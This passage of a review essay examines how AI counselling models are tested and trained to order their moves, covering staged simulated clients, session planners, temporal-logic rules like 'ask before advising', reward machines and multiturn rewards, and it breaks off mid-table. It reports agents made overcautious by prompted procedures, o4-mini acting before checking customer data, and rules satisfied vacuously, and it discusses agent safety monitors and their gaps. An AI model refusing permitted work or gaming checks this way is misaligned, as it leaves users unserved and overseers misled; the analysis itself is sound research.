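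Comparing how often models and clinicians make each move would be a poor test of order, since a model could match all ten of the clinicians' rates and still plan in the first minute and set goals in the last. Requiring the model to match the clinician's move at each point is stricter, because a reflection in the wrong place doesn't count. But this treats one clinician's choice as the right answer. Yang and colleagues object to this kind of test because a competent counsellor may give a good reply that differs from the one in the transcript.

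A second clinician might not match the first very often either. The five psychologists labelled the therapist's turns but didn't write their own, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 63 per cent. If other experienced therapists matched the original clinician 65 per cent of the time, the models would already be close to the practical limit, but they would be far from it if the therapists matched 90 per cent of the time. Asking a few psychologists to continue the same sessions would provide this human score and take little more work than the labelling did.

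Measuring how closely models resemble therapists is still useful for finding differences that deserve a closer look. For example, model-led sessions include fewer exercises, and a client can't practise a skill that the therapist never introduces. The models also ask more questions, but this is less clearly a fault, because a client who has just begun to type may need to explain more than one who is halfway through a course of therapy.

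Models can also be judged by users' opinions. In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for behaviours that predict how users perceive the quality of a session. GPT-4 scored slightly below human therapists overall but handled advice better, and a customized prompt further reduced its inappropriate advice. By this standard, a model could score higher by departing from what therapists usually do. But people may like a conversation without acting on it, a weakness of perceived quality also seen in Feng's experiment.

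A simulated client can also react directly to bad timing. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates smokers who will discuss next steps only after voicing both sides of their ambivalence and then more reasons to change. If the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, the client ends the session.

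The researchers compared three counsellors, all running on GPT-5.2. One was deliberately confrontational, one followed motivational interviewing, and one also received information about the client's current stage.

| Counsellor | Reached commitment, ordinary simulated clients | Reached commitment, staged clients | Reflections per question, staged clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 0.17 |
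| Motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% | 0.90 |
| Motivational interviewing, told the stage | 100% | 99% | 0.63 |

The ordinary simulated clients, who had no stages, were so agreeable that even the confrontational counsellor succeeded with 89 per cent of them. With the staged clients, the three counsellors' success rates differed clearly. The reflection-to-question ratio ranked the two better counsellors in the wrong order, since the one with fewer reflections per question succeeded four times as often.

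But that counsellor received the same signals that determined when the client would move on. Its 99 per cent shows that a model can follow a sequence when it is told its current position. The counsellor without those signals had to judge the client's readiness from the conversation, as a human would, and usually failed.

Zhu and colleagues developed the stages with experts in motivational interviewing and drew the client profiles from conversations with real smokers, but they themselves wrote the rules for when a simulated client leaves. Real smokers may tolerate an early suggestion, or even want one. The simulation can therefore measure whether a counsellor follows the experts' preferred order, but not whether that order helps people quit.

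## Planning the sequence of a counselling session

The tools that Baldo and colleagues gave to language models select one move at a time. In *CounselTraj*, Zhiyang Qi and Michimasa Inaba plan a whole session in advance, including what the client does, and then have a language model write the conversation. Model judges strongly preferred these conversations to ones written without a plan. These results show that a plan suited to the client helps, but they don't show how much the order matters, because Qi and Inaba didn't compare any plan with the same moves in a different order.

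### Hill's stages and the ESConv conversations

The idea that a supportive conversation should move through stages is much older. The psychologist Clara Hill described three: exploring the problem, helping the person gain insight into themselves, and deciding what action to take. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted these stages for chatbots in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. They replaced insight with comforting because they thought reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour was difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers.

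They taught the stages to online workers and paired those who passed a test (425 of 5,449 applicants) with people who had a personal problem. The result was ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 typed conversations (1,300 in the current release). Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reassuring or making a suggestion. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) treats ESConv as a conservative example of real support, since the supporters weren't professional counsellors.

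Liu and colleagues report that supporters "generally follow" the stages, but they don't give a rate. Questions were most common early on and suggestions came later, while comforting stayed fairly constant. The supporters were clearly following a pattern, but the most frequent sequences suggest it was looser than three successive stages, since supporters returned to exploring after comforting. About 20 of every 1,000 runs of three supporter messages went from a question to reassurance and back to a question. Questions made up 20.9 per cent of messages and reassurance 16.1 per cent, so random order would produce only about 7 such runs per 1,000 (0.209 × 0.161 × 0.209 = 0.0070).

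A better measure of whether supporters kept to the stages would be the share of conversations in which they asked a question before making their first suggestion. ESConv contained 3,109 questions and 2,323 suggestions, so random order would give about 57 per cent. A much higher figure would suggest that supporters explored first. Researchers would need to use the label on each message rather than each turn, because *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) found two or more strategies in 17.7 per cent of supporter turns.

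Liu and colleagues also came close to testing order with real people. They trained a small chatbot to choose a strategy before each reply, and made a second version that chose strategies at random, in the same proportions as ESConv. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the trained version overall by 56 to 36, with the rest tied. They also thought it made more helpful suggestions (48 to 27), but its lead for comforting (47 to 39) could easily be due to chance.

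Matching the proportions makes it unlikely that one chatbot won simply by using better strategies more often. However, the random version also ignored what the person had just said. It could respond to "hello" with a suggestion, which would be irrelevant as well as out of order.

### From human sessions to a plan

Qi and Inaba started with KokoroChat, a collection of hour-long Japanese text sessions in which trained counsellors play both roles. They selected 1,006 sessions with at least 80 messages and a feedback score of at least 80 from the person playing the client. Language models labelled each message with one of 11 counsellor moves or 14 client moves. The models' agreement with two crowd workers was moderate (kappa of about 0.65 for counsellor moves and 0.55 for client moves), almost as high as the workers' agreement with each other. Asking permission has no separate label, so the planner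 can't learn to put it before advice.

The researchers wanted to expand short synthetic dialogues, so they had a model condense each KokoroChat session into a Chinese dialogue of about 25 messages. They then trained the planner to predict the full session's sequence of moves from the short version.

To plan a new session, the planner begins with greetings and then alternates between counsellor and client. At each step, it scores the possible moves:

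score = 4.0 × log-probability from the trained model
+ 0.08 × log frequency at this stage of a session
+ 0.12 × log frequency after the previous move
+ 0.01 × log overall frequency
+ 1.18 × fit to the content + 0.50 × fit to the phase
− 1.85 × repetition + 0.52 × variety

The frequencies come from KokoroChat and have far less influence than the trained model. If a question is six times as common as a suggestion after the client's last move, it gains an advantage of 0.12 × ln 6 = 0.22 points, the same as if the trained model had judged it about 5 per cent more probable. The planner picks the best move if it leads by more than 0.48 points, and otherwise draws from the leading few.

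Some of the order comes from rules that Qi and Inaba wrote by hand. The phase score favours open questions and reflections early in a session and suggestions and information later, and other rules exclude premature suggestions. The plans would therefore delay advice even if the trained model had learned nothing about when human counsellors give it.

Finally, a language model writes the session from the short dialogue and the plan, though it may depart from the plan to keep the conversation natural. Qi and Inaba relabelled 600 finished dialogues and found that 57.7 per cent of the moves matched the plan in the planned order. The score is based on the longest sequence of moves that the plan and the dialogue share in the same order. If the plan is question, reflection, suggestion and the model writes question, suggestion, reflection, that sequence has two moves, so the score is two thirds.

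It is hard to tell whether 57.7 per cent is high. Labelling errors lower it, but even unrelated sessions would partly match because they open with greetings and repeat the same common moves. Scoring each dialogue against another dialogue's plan would provide a baseline.

### What a plan adds, and what a good fit adds

Qi and Inaba tested the method on 600 short dialogues, 200 from each of three synthetic Chinese collections. They compared six versions of each dialogue: the original, an expansion without a plan, and expansions with four kinds of plan. One plan came from a different dialogue. A general-purpose model wrote two more, one with no examples (zero-shot) and one after seeing three plans from highly rated human sessions (few-shot). The trained planner wrote the fourth.

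Two model judges received all six versions together, in random order, and scored each from 0 to 5 on the session's completeness, the counsellor's interventions and the client's engagement. The table gives the averages.

| Version | SmileChat | CPsyCounD | PsyDTCorpus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93 | 1.90 | 3.24 | 2.36 |
| Expanded directly | 2.49 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| Borrowed plan | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.41 |
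| Zero-shot plan | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.97 | 3.61 |
| Few-shot plan | 3.71 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 3.87 |
| Trained planner | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.18 | 4.24 |

On SmileChat, a borrowed plan adds 1.07 points to direct expansion, which is the benefit of having any realistic plan. Replacing it with a plan made for the right dialogue adds another 0.72. Across all three collections, the two gains are 0.98 and 0.83, but they come from different parts of the score:

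| Average gain | Borrowed plan over no plan | Fitted plan over borrowed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| Counsellor's interventions | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Client's engagement | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Any realistic plan can make a dialogue look like a complete session, but the counsellor's replies are more likely to help if the plan suits the client's problem.

The benefit of a realistic plan may be partly an artefact. Direct expansion is a weak baseline, since it made the PsyDTCorpus dialogues worse than the originals, and the borrowed plan only restored their original quality. The judges may also have been able to tell which versions had plans, because the planned dialogues were written with a bracketed label beside each message and the judges' instructions mention such labels. Neither problem affects the comparison between borrowed and fitted plans.

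Training a planner helps less when the original dialogue is longer. The trained planner beat the few-shot plan by 0.57 on SmileChat, where the original dialogues average about 6 turns, but by only 0.19 on PsyDTCorpus, where they average 18. With a reasonably long dialogue and three examples, a general-purpose model can plan almost as well as the trained planner.

### The missing shuffled control

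A borrowed plan is a sensible sequence for somebody else, with greetings first, exploration early and suggestions later. Its lower score therefore shows the effect of poor fit rather than poor order. The comparison with direct expansion doesn't isolate order either, because a plan also determines the length of the session, the mix of moves and how the client behaves.

To test order, Qi and Inaba could take each fitted plan and shuffle the counsellor's moves among the counsellor's turns. The client's moves, the plan's length and the number of each kind of counsellor move would stay the same. A second version could shuffle moves only within each fifth of the session, which would disturb the local order but preserve the broad stages. The same model would then write a session from each plan. Since the model can repair a strange plan as it writes, the researchers would have to relabel the written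 sessions to check that the order had changed.

Shuffling all the moves would create some absurd sequences, such as a client giving a short factual answer right after a suggestion. Judges might object to these rather than to early advice. Swapping only the first suggestion with an earlier question would be a less disruptive test.

Neither the main experiment nor the appendices include a control of this kind. The closest analysis compares dialogues with PsyDial-D4, another counselling collection, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Highly rated KokoroChat sessions were closer to PsyDial-D4 than a set of planned dialogues was in the frequency of single moves (0.061 against 0.100), but the planned dialogues were closer in pairs of consecutive moves (0.253 against 0.286). Frequency and order can therefore give different rankings, but this analysis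 doesn't show which matters more to the quality of a session.

Even a shuffled control would need a different rubric. The existing one penalizes abrupt advice, so part of a shuffled session's loss of points would be built into the rubric.

### Scoring replies and whole sessions

Qi and Inaba used the method to write 10,964 dialogues and trained a counsellor model, CounselTrajLM, on them. They compared it with nine other Chinese counselling models. To test single replies, they had each model continue 1,278 passages from counselling dialogues in professional books, and judges scored eight skills from 1 to 5. To test whole sessions, they had each model counsel 100 simulated clients, and judges used the same range to score six qualities, including empathy, safety and the coherence of the process.

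| Model | Single replies | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
| CounselTrajLM | 3.34 (1st) | 4.70 (1st) |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.24 (2nd) | 3.82 (2nd) |
| MindChat | 2.34 (6th) | 1.83 (8th) |
| PsyChat | 1.80 (9th) | 2.03 (7th) |

The two evaluations ranked the ten models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93 and the same top three and last place. A developer who graded only single replies would pick the same winner, CounselTrajLM, but badly underestimate its lead over SoulChat2.0, which was 0.10 on single replies and 0.88 on sequences. PsyChat also overtook MindChat on sequences, despite writing much weaker single replies.

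The larger lead is not clear evidence that CounselTrajLM orders its sessions better. If better order explained the lead, it should be largest on process coherence and progress. It was 0.84 there, slightly below the average over the six qualities, and 1.03 on exploration and intervention. The judges may have preferred CounselTrajLM's sessions in general. A familiar style could also have helped, since GPT-5.5 wrote the training dialogues and GPT-5.4 was one of the two judges.

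### Can a model judge a whole session?

Qi and Inaba also asked three psychology undergraduates to compare dialogues. The students preferred the planned versions to the originals in 71 to 76 per cent of judgements, depending on the collection. When the planned dialogues were compared with ones from professional books, the students preferred the planned ones 28 per cent of the time and the book ones 46 per cent. But the students never compared a fitted plan with a borrowed one, so all the evidence that fit helps comes from model judges.

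Other researchers have found that models judge whole sessions about as well as people do. In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari (2025) had a model compare pairs of sessions on nine skills drawn from Hill's three stages. The model agreed with PhD-level annotators on 83 to 86 per cent of decisions. *MindEval* (2025) also concludes that models can judge as well as clinical psychologists.

However, human raters often agree only modestly. In *StoryMI* (2026), two experts who rated 120 dialogues reached an overall kappa of 0.51, though they agreed much more closely on adherence to motivational interviewing (0.79). In *TherapyGym* (2026), a model's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.56 on average, while an earlier study of human raters using the same scale reported a reliability of 0.59. A model that matches people this closely may be as good a judge as can be expected, but it could still miss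 small differences between sessions.

None of these checks shows whether order affects a judge's judgments. The sessions differed in wording, warmth and many other ways, so a judge could agree with experts even if sequence had no effect on its judgments. Madani and Srihari's judge scores each of Hill's stages separately, so a chatbot could score well on all three even if it went through them in reverse. Some of the skills do involve timing, though, such as checking that a person is ready before making a plan.

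Judges may also reward counsellors for avoiding difficult moments. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports scores for 19 counsellor models tested with cooperative and resistant simulated clients. General-purpose models scored highest, although they responded to resistance mainly by explaining psychology and asking for information. The paper concludes that the judge favoured fluency and avoidance. That is plausible, but clients cooperated with these models in more than 70 per cent of turns, so explaining and asking may also have worked, at least on simulated clients.

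### Choosing a strategy at each turn

A plan that includes the client's moves is useful for inventing a dialogue, but a real client won't follow it. CounselTrajLM makes no plan during a conversation. It learns to write the next reply from planned sessions, so any order in its moves has to come from those examples.

In *Steering the Compass*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed plans are too inflexible, so they have a model choose a strategy at every turn. They created 9,688 synthetic cognitive behavioural therapy sessions in which each counsellor reply is labelled with one of eight strategies, including listening, guiding the client to explore, reframing a negative thought and wrapping up. One model reads the conversation and predicts the next strategy, and another writes a reply that follows it.

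One example shows how using a strategy can affect order. Without a strategy, a model asked the client in a single turn what evidence supported a negative belief and how to reframe it. With a strategy, the model chose guidance and asked only about the reasoning behind the belief. In another example, a client had already described a negative thought and its effects. The model without a strategy asked about them again, while the model with one summarized them and moved on. To keep to an order, a model therefore has to recognize when a stage is finished as well as avoid skipping stages.

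The measured gains are less convincing. Choosing strategies raised GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the dataset's replies from 4.7 to 6.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 9.1 to 13.2, but five models trained on the dataset gained only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash had written the dataset's dialogues, which may be why it gained the most.

Before training, the models chose reframing and new thoughts too often, and often failed to account for the context behind the client's feelings. After training, they predicted much more accurately when to listen or guide. This is promising for the order of a session, because listening and guidance are meant to prepare for reframing. But accuracy here measures agreement with the synthetic counsellor's choice, not benefit to a client.

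Wang and colleagues also tested whole conversations with 20 simulated clients. The clients' average rating of their positive emotions rose from 2.04 to 3.10 with a trained 8-billion-parameter model that chose strategies, and to 2.97 with GPT-4o. The two models differed in training as well as in whether they chose strategies, so either difference could explain the gap.

*PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) likewise has a model identify the current stage (exploration, comforting or action) and pick a strategy before each reply. It also tracks the client's emotions and checks replies for risk, so its results don't isolate the effect of the stages. To measure that effect, researchers could have one trained model counsel the same clients twice, once with strategies chosen to suit the conversation and once with the same strategies in a different order.

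## Writing "ask before advising" as a checkable rule

Qi and Inaba wrote rules by hand to keep premature suggestions out of their plans. Software engineers write rules like these in a precise notation called temporal logic, and a short program can check any conversation against them once someone has labelled its moves. If the labels are correct, the program makes no mistakes about order. Labelling the moves correctly is harder, and so is writing a rule that a model can't obey in some useless way.

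### From a sentence to a program

In plain words, the rule is that a helper gives no advice until they have asked a question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*, explain that computer scientists first used linear temporal logic for programs that never stop. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced a version for finite sequences in 2013, because AI applications usually deal with sequences that end, as conversations do. In this version, the rule is:

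(¬a U q) ∨ G ¬a

Here *a* means "this move is advice", *q* means "this move is a question", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or". U means "until". The condition on its left must hold at every step until the one on its right is met, and the one on its right must eventually be met. G means "always", from the current step to the end. The formula means "no advice until a question, or no advice at all". Without the second half, a helper who only listened would break the rule, because U requires a question to occur.

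Small errors can change what a formula allows. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pattern for a booking system in which customers must pay before getting a ticket. But the second half of its formula means that the customer never pays, when it should mean that the customer never gets a ticket. As printed, the formula allows a customer to get a ticket without ever paying.

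Each step here is one of the helper's moves, with one label. If each step were a whole turn, "Stop drinking for a month. How does that sound?" would be advice and a question at the same step, and it would pass because the formula only forbids advice at steps before the first question.

This program applies the rule and counts a penalty for each piece of advice that comes too soon:

```
asked = False
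penalty = 0
for move in helper_moves:
    if move == "question":
        asked = True
    elif move == "advice" and not asked:
        penalty = penalty + 1
```

Apart from the running total, the program remembers only whether the helper has asked a question. It is therefore a machine with two states:

| Current state | After a reflection | After a question | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | stay in "not asked" | go to "asked" | stay in "not asked", penalty of 1 |
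| Asked | stay in "asked" | stay in "asked" | stay in "asked" |

### Adding a rule about reflections

Suppose a developer also wants every question to come directly after a reflection. The formula is G(q → Y r), where *r* means "this move is a reflection", the arrow means "if … then", and Y means "at the previous step". Only the helper's moves count as steps, so the client can speak in between. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023) defines Y as false at the first step, so a helper who opens with a question breaks the reflection rule.

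The table applies both rules to a sequence of six moves.

| Step | Move | Asking rule | Reflection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | | broken |
| 2 | Advise | met | |
| 3 | Reflect | | |
| 4 | Question | | met |
| 5 | Reflect | | |
| 6 | Advise | met | |

The sequence satisfies the asking rule and breaks the reflection rule once in two chances.

A forward-looking version of the formula gives a different result. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) lists this version, which here would be G(X q → r), where X means "at the next step". If the next move is a question, the current one must be a reflection. An opening question is never tested, so the six moves pass with one success in one chance. This version may suit counselling better, since a helper who opens with "What brings you here?" has nothing to reflect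 yet.

### Pass marks, percentages and reference sequences

The simplest score is pass or fail. Under the usual convention, which *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) follows, a single violation means the whole sequence fails the rule. A helper who forgets to reflect before one question in 50 gets the same score as a helper who never reflects.

Cecconi and colleagues instead calculate how often the helper followed the rule, as a share of the times it applied. The six moves score 100 per cent on the asking rule and 50 per cent on the reflection rule. Cecconi and colleagues warn against averaging such scores. If one rule succeeds 100 times out of 100 and another succeeds one time out of two, the average is 75 per cent, although there was only one violation in 102 chances.

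Scoring by percentage also rewards helpers for giving more advice. A helper who gives one piece of advice, asks a question and then gives nine more pieces of advice scores 90 per cent on the asking rule, while one who starts the same way but gives no advice after the question scores zero. Both made the same mistake once, and the program above gives each a penalty of 1.

Developers who test AI agents often compare the log of an agent's actions with a reference log. Exact matching requires the same actions in the same order. In-order matching requires the reference actions to appear in the right order but ignores any extra ones. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other. With "reflect, question, advise" as the reference, the results are:

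| Sequence | Exact match | In-order match | Edit distance | Asking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reflect, question, advise | yes | yes | 0 | met |
| reflect, reflect, question, advise | no | yes | 1 | met |
| advise, reflect, question, advise | no | yes | 1 | broken |
| reflect, question | no | no | 1 | met |
| question, advise, reflect, question, reflect, advise | no | yes | 3 | met |

In-order matching misses the violation in the third row because it treats the early advice as an extra move and ignores it. Edit distance penalizes that advice no more than a harmless extra reflection, and it gives the worst score to the six-move sequence, which obeys the rule. A reference sequence makes sense when there is one correct procedure. Good conversations can follow many different sequences, so a rule that forbids one mistake and allows everything else fits better.

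### Giving the reward a memory

The reward function should penalize "You could keep Monday to Thursday free of alcohol for a month" only if the assistant hasn't yet asked a question. It can't do this if it reads only the current message, just as the reply-only grader couldn't distinguish the two versions of the drinking example.

Researchers call a reward "Markov" if it depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. It also provides efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies (ways of choosing actions), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. "Question then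 advice is better than advice then question" is a ranking of trajectories. The limit applies to rewards that use the same states as the environment, so adding information to the state can remove the limit.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes a way to add that information. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state and issues rewards as events occur. It can express sequences, loops and conditions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a marketplace. The reward at the marketplace is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine's state has to record which metal the agent found.

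Whether two states are enough for this rule depends on which published definition of a reward machine is used. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) bases the reward on the machine's current state and the latest event. The two-state machine works under this definition, because advice given in the "not asked" state can produce the penalty. *RM-VLM* (2026) bases the reward on the states before and after the event. Under this definition, a reflection and a piece of early advice would earn the same reward, because both would leave the machine in "not asked". Adding a third state, "advised too soon", would allow them to earn different rewards.

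The reward is Markov again once the machine's state is available, because the state and the current move together determine the penalty. The model in training also needs to know the state, and in *RM-VLM* it can choose its action based on both the environment and the machine's state. A language model that sees the full transcript can usually tell whether it has asked a question, so the added memory matters most for the grader.

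### Checking agents and conversations

Temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The rules are often simple. *Agentproof* (2026) tested 15 practical safety policies for agents, and small finite-state machines could express all of them. *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that labels the messages in a conversation and checks rules about what came before them.

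Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) provide some of the clearest numbers in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, checks each action an agent is about to take with a software tool. One of their rules, that an agent may issue a refund only after checking the policy, has the same form as the asking rule. They tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

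| How the agent learned or followed the procedure | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judged each action | 24% | 98% |
| Formal rules checked each action | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed only 18 per cent of what the procedure allowed. ContrAgent avoided this excess caution, perhaps partly because it gives a blocked agent the step to take first, such as checking the policy.

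These results show that enforcement works well when the rules are right. They are weaker evidence of how easy it is to write the right rules, because Xiao and colleagues built theirs from the same procedures that determined which tasks were forbidden. When they applied the rules to recorded runs by other models, the rules caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe ones. Almost all of the rest were missed because no rule covered them, and hardly any because an event was mislabelled.

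Xiao and colleagues also checked recorded customer-service conversations that another benchmark had passed based only on the final state of a database. In 46 per cent of the telecom conversations that o4-mini had passed, the model acted before looking up the customer's data usage, which is much like advising before asking.

Tool calls are easy to label because the software records them by name, but conversational moves need interpretation. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label each event and temporal logic to check the order. They tested this on agents that delivered parcels, cooked meals or did science experiments in text-based simulations. The labels were 77 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the model and the simulation. Small models that only labelled events for the logic to check detected violations at least as well as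 large models that judged the whole log.

Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably help them, so part of their difficulty was reasoning about order. But these judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The comparison also somewhat favours the logic. The answer key came from the same logic with perfect labels, so the combined method could lose points only through labelling errors.

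This monitor would need a change to work for the asking rule. It restarts the rule after each violation so that it can count repeated violations, but it also restarts whenever the rule is satisfied. A question satisfies the asking rule, so the monitor would restart and require another question, and it would count the next piece of advice as a violation. It would report two violations in the six-move sequence, which has none. Restarting only after a violation gives the same result as the two-state machine.

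### Obeying the rule without helping

A formula can close some loopholes in the "ask before advising" rule, but most fixes also require someone to judge what the client or helper meant.

| Problem | What a formula can add | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The helper never advises | A request for advice must eventually get some | Whether the client asked for advice |
| The helper asks and advises without pausing | The client must speak in between | Nothing, since changes of speaker are visible |
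| The helper asks once, then advises repeatedly | Each piece of advice needs a new question | Where one piece of advice ends and the next begins |
| The question is empty | Nothing that solves the problem | Whether the answer could affect the advice |
| The client is in danger | Danger lifts the ban on advice | Whether the client is in danger |
| The client has already given the facts | Sufficient facts lift the ban | Whether they are sufficient for this advice |

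A helper who never advises passes because the rule never applies. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) calls such a rule "vacuously" satisfied. Cecconi and colleagues' percentage would be zero divided by zero, so it is undefined, which seems more sensible than a perfect score. A rule should require advice only when the client asks for it, because some people only want to talk. This can be written as G(d → F a), where *d* means that the client asks for advice and F means "eventually". A checker can't tell that a helper has broken this rule until the conversation ends, because the advice could still come.

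Empty questions, such as "Beer or wine?", are harder to deal with. Requiring a new question before each piece of advice might produce more of them. Alamdari and colleagues warn of a "Formalism Trap", in which a formal rule fails to capture the full meaning of a social concept. People want the helper to learn something before advising, but the rule only checks that a question came first.

Developers could test for learning by changing the client's answer and having the model write its advice again. If "I've never tried to stop" and "I stopped for a month last spring" always lead to the same advice, the question probably made no difference. The scripted friend in Feng's experiment would fail this test. But someone would still have to decide whether two pieces of advice are the same, and sometimes the same advice is right whatever the client says.

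### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors can do more damage here than in a simple tally, because one error can change how the machine scores every later move. Suppose a helper reflects ten times and then advises without having asked anything, and the labeller mistakes 5 per cent of reflections for questions. The chance of at least one such mistake, which is enough to hide the violation, is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Conversely, if the labeller misses a helper's only question, every later piece of advice is penalised. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct, but the proof assumes perfect labels.

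Some ways of labelling would make errors unavoidable. *CounselTraj*'s prompt for labelling clients' utterances keeps only the main function of each one. If a developer labelled helpers' turns the same way, "You could take a month off. Have you tried that?" would be labelled either advice or a question, and the other move would go unrecorded. In *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026), a study of chatbots for language learners, coders gave each turn up to two labels. Two labels would capture both moves here, but coders would also have to record which came first.

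### Exceptions

A client who says "I've taken all my tablets" needs urgent advice, whether or not the helper has asked anything. Clients may also ask for advice directly, or explain their situation so fully that another question would suggest the helper wasn't listening. The first two exceptions are easy to add to the formula:

(¬a U (q ∨ e ∨ d)) ∨ G ¬a

Here *e* means that the client is in danger and *d* again means that the client asks for advice, so the steps now have to include what the client says. But this version lifts the ban for the rest of the conversation. If a client asked the helper to recommend a dentist, the helper could then give unprompted advice about drinking.

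De Giacomo and colleagues show how to write more limited exceptions, using an extended logic in which one rule can refer to the status of another. A rule can apply only in certain circumstances, so a developer could lift the ban during an emergency and restore it afterwards. A rule can also require a remedy when someone breaks another rule. A helper who advised too soon might have to ask how the advice fits, much as raters of motivational interviewing accept permission that comes just after the advice. When two rules conflict, one can take priority, such as when an emergency requires immediate advice but the helper hasn't yet asked a question.

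Sufficient facts are harder to define because they depend on the advice. A helper may need to know whether a client gets withdrawal symptoms, which can be dangerous, before suggesting a month without alcohol, but not before suggesting a drinking diary. The label would therefore have to describe how the client's story relates to a particular suggestion, which is a judgement about meaning.

The harm from a wrong label also varies between exceptions. Missing an emergency could delay urgent help, while a false alarm might only let some advice through early. A developer should therefore have the labeller treat doubtful cases as emergencies, even if the checker then misses some ordinary violations.

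## Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

A question's usefulness depends on what the helper does with the answer, so a rule about order can't be used to distinguish a useful question from "Beer or wine?" Another approach is to continue the conversation for a few turns and reward the question if the result is better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *CollabLLM*. The model asked more questions than before, and people who wrote documents with it were more satisfied. But the training relied on a simulated user who answers when asked, and a later experiment suggests that gains from training with such users may disappear with real ones.

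### Why raters prefer an immediate answer

To collect preferences, developers usually ask raters to rank several candidate replies to a conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess what users mean. In their example, a user asks about football, a word that means different sports to different people. A reply that assumes one sport looks complete, while a reply that asks which sport the user means hasn't helped the user yet. The rater never sees the better answer the question might have led to.

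Zhang and colleagues therefore judged replies later in the conversation. When a reply asked a clarifying question, a simulated user answered it, the model gave its final answer, and the label depended on whether the user got the answer they wanted. They simulated several users who meant different things and preferred the reply that satisfied the most. If six users in ten mean soccer, answering about soccer satisfies six, while asking first could satisfy all ten. When the two tied, they preferred the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Models trained on these labels matched users' intended answers 4 to 5 per cent better than models trained on ordinary labels.

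### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM looks further ahead and also covers open-ended tasks such as writing. After the model writes a reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more exchanges. The researchers run three such continuations from the same reply, score each resulting conversation as a whole, and average the scores. In symbols, the "multiturn-aware reward" for a reply *m* is:

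MR(m) = E[R\*(h + m + f)]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *f* is a possible continuation, R\* is the score for the whole conversation, and E means the average over continuations. The score has three parts:

R\* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference the assistant never sees, such as a finished article or the correct answer to a maths problem. Tokens are pieces of words that the user has to read or write, so the second part is a burden on the user. For interactivity, a model judge rates how engaging the assistant was, from 0 to 1.

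Each token adds λ to the penalty, up to a maximum of 1. For coding and maths, λ was 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens and further tokens add nothing. The untrained model averaged 3,400 tokens per maths conversation in testing, so the penalty gives little incentive to shorten the longest conversations.

The model writes several replies at the same point in the conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Since these replies share the same history, their scores can differ only because of the replies themselves and what follows. Each reply therefore gets its own score, whereas the whole-conversation grader in the drinking example gave every reply the same return. The formula has no rule that questions should come first, and most of a question's reward has to come from the replies after it.

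### A draft and a question

In an invented example, the man who drinks after work asks an assistant for a plan to cut down. He won't follow any plan that rules out drinking with friends on Fridays, but he hasn't mentioned this. The assistant could write a complete plan for an alcohol-free month, or it could ask, "Which evenings would be hardest to change?" Task success here is how well the latest plan suits him, and λ is 0.0005.

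| | Task success | Cost | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
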